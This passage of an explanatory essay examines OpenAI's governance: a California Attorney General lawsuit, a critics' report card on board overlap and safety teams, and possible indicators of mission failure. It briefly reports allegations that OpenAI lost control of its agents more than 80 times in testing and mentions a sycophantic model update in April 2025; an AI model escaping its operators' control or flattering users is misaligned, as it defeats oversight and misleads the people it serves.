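In November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and obstructed the state's investigation. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which apply to any business. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also led with the nuisance claim. Bonta had said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI prioritised safety. A year later, his office probably found it easier to show that OpenAI had harmed a particular company than that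 it had failed to benefit humanity.

### The critics' report card

Critics marked the agreement's first anniversary with an *OpenAI Report Card*, which was online by late October 2026. Its opening names no author, but it was probably produced by the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. The report card refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that the coalition sent him a letter that month. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, two coalition members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), had already called for the federal securities regulator to step in.

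Critics say OpenAI met the minimum governance requirements but not their intent. In September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only on its board. Nine of its 11 directors still also sit on the company's board, and Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. The critics also object to the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission and to the closure of four safety teams in about two years.

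OpenAI told Bonta in 2025 that its critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. At the Musk trial, it argued that no ordinary non-profit could raise enough money to build advanced AI. After the Hugging Face attack, it slowed some training, promised new safeguards, and asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits.

The critics' point about the overlapping boards is well supported, since anyone can count the shared directors. Their point about staffing is less convincing. The report card claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the relevant clause only obliges the company to provide resources that the Foundation reasonably requests. Christiano's appointment also shows the limits of such a requirement, because OpenAI would have complied just as fully by appointing someone who knew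 nothing about AI.

### Whether any indicator would show the mission failing

Measuring whether OpenAI's mission has failed would first require deciding what "all of humanity" means, and OpenAI's texts support three readings. Suppose a translation model saves 1,000 customers £50 each but costs one translator £30,000 in lost work. The mission succeeds if it is to benefit humanity as a whole, because the net benefit is £20,000. It fails if every person has to gain, because the translator is worse off. It succeeds if everyone only needs access, because the translator can use the model too.

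OpenAI has suggested one indicator of its own. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) proposes tracking the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value that people actually get from it. This is a useful thing to study, but the gap can mislead:

| | Value AI could provide | Value people get | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Next year, if models improve quickly | 200 | 50 | 150 |
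| Next year, if models do not improve | 100 | 25 | 75 |

People do best in the case where the gap is widest. The value they get would be a better indicator than the gap, but somebody would still have to measure it, and measuring it by revenue or hours of use would bring back the problems with profit and engagement.

One promise in the Charter is closer to a test. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Companies rarely describe in advance what would make them change course. But OpenAI would judge the rival's values and chances itself. The promise is also not in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding.

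OpenAI's annual report is the obvious place for an indicator of failure. OpenAI had not yet published its first report in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain listed eight governance topics for it to cover, such as how the safety committee has used its powers and how directors manage their divided loyalties. The critics also want OpenAI to justify the Foundation's spending, but even they do not suggest a figure that would show whether people are better off.

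The *Public Benefit Report* (2026) from Anthropic, a competitor with a similar legal form, goes somewhat further by defining success under five headings, including shared prosperity and solving the technical problems of AI safety. Most examples in its foreword are successes that the company chose, but one could become a real test. In Burkina Faso, dashboards made with Anthropic's model Claude showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762, under 30%, had given birth with a health worker present. If Anthropic published that share every year, readers could see whether births became safer after the dashboards were introduced or only the records improved.

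Procedural duties have advantages over a figure like this. A committee can respond to a danger that nobody thought to measure, and it can overrule good scores, which OpenAI's managers failed to do before the sycophantic update of April 2025. Duties also give somebody the authority to block a release. But they mainly prevent harm. A committee that can stop a dangerous model has no way of showing that the models it approves do any good, and it can follow every procedure while the benefits go to a few people.

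The memorandum also leaves room for a measure. It requires reports that "demonstrate" the company's progress, which gives OpenAI little reason to include bad news. But it also makes senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter, with an agenda set in advance, and the office could ask them what result would convince OpenAI that its mission was failing. OpenAI might answer, for example, that it would be failing if people given free access in a randomised trial were no healthier and earned no more after two years than people without it. If OpenAI had no answer, Bonta would know in advance that the annual report could only describe success.
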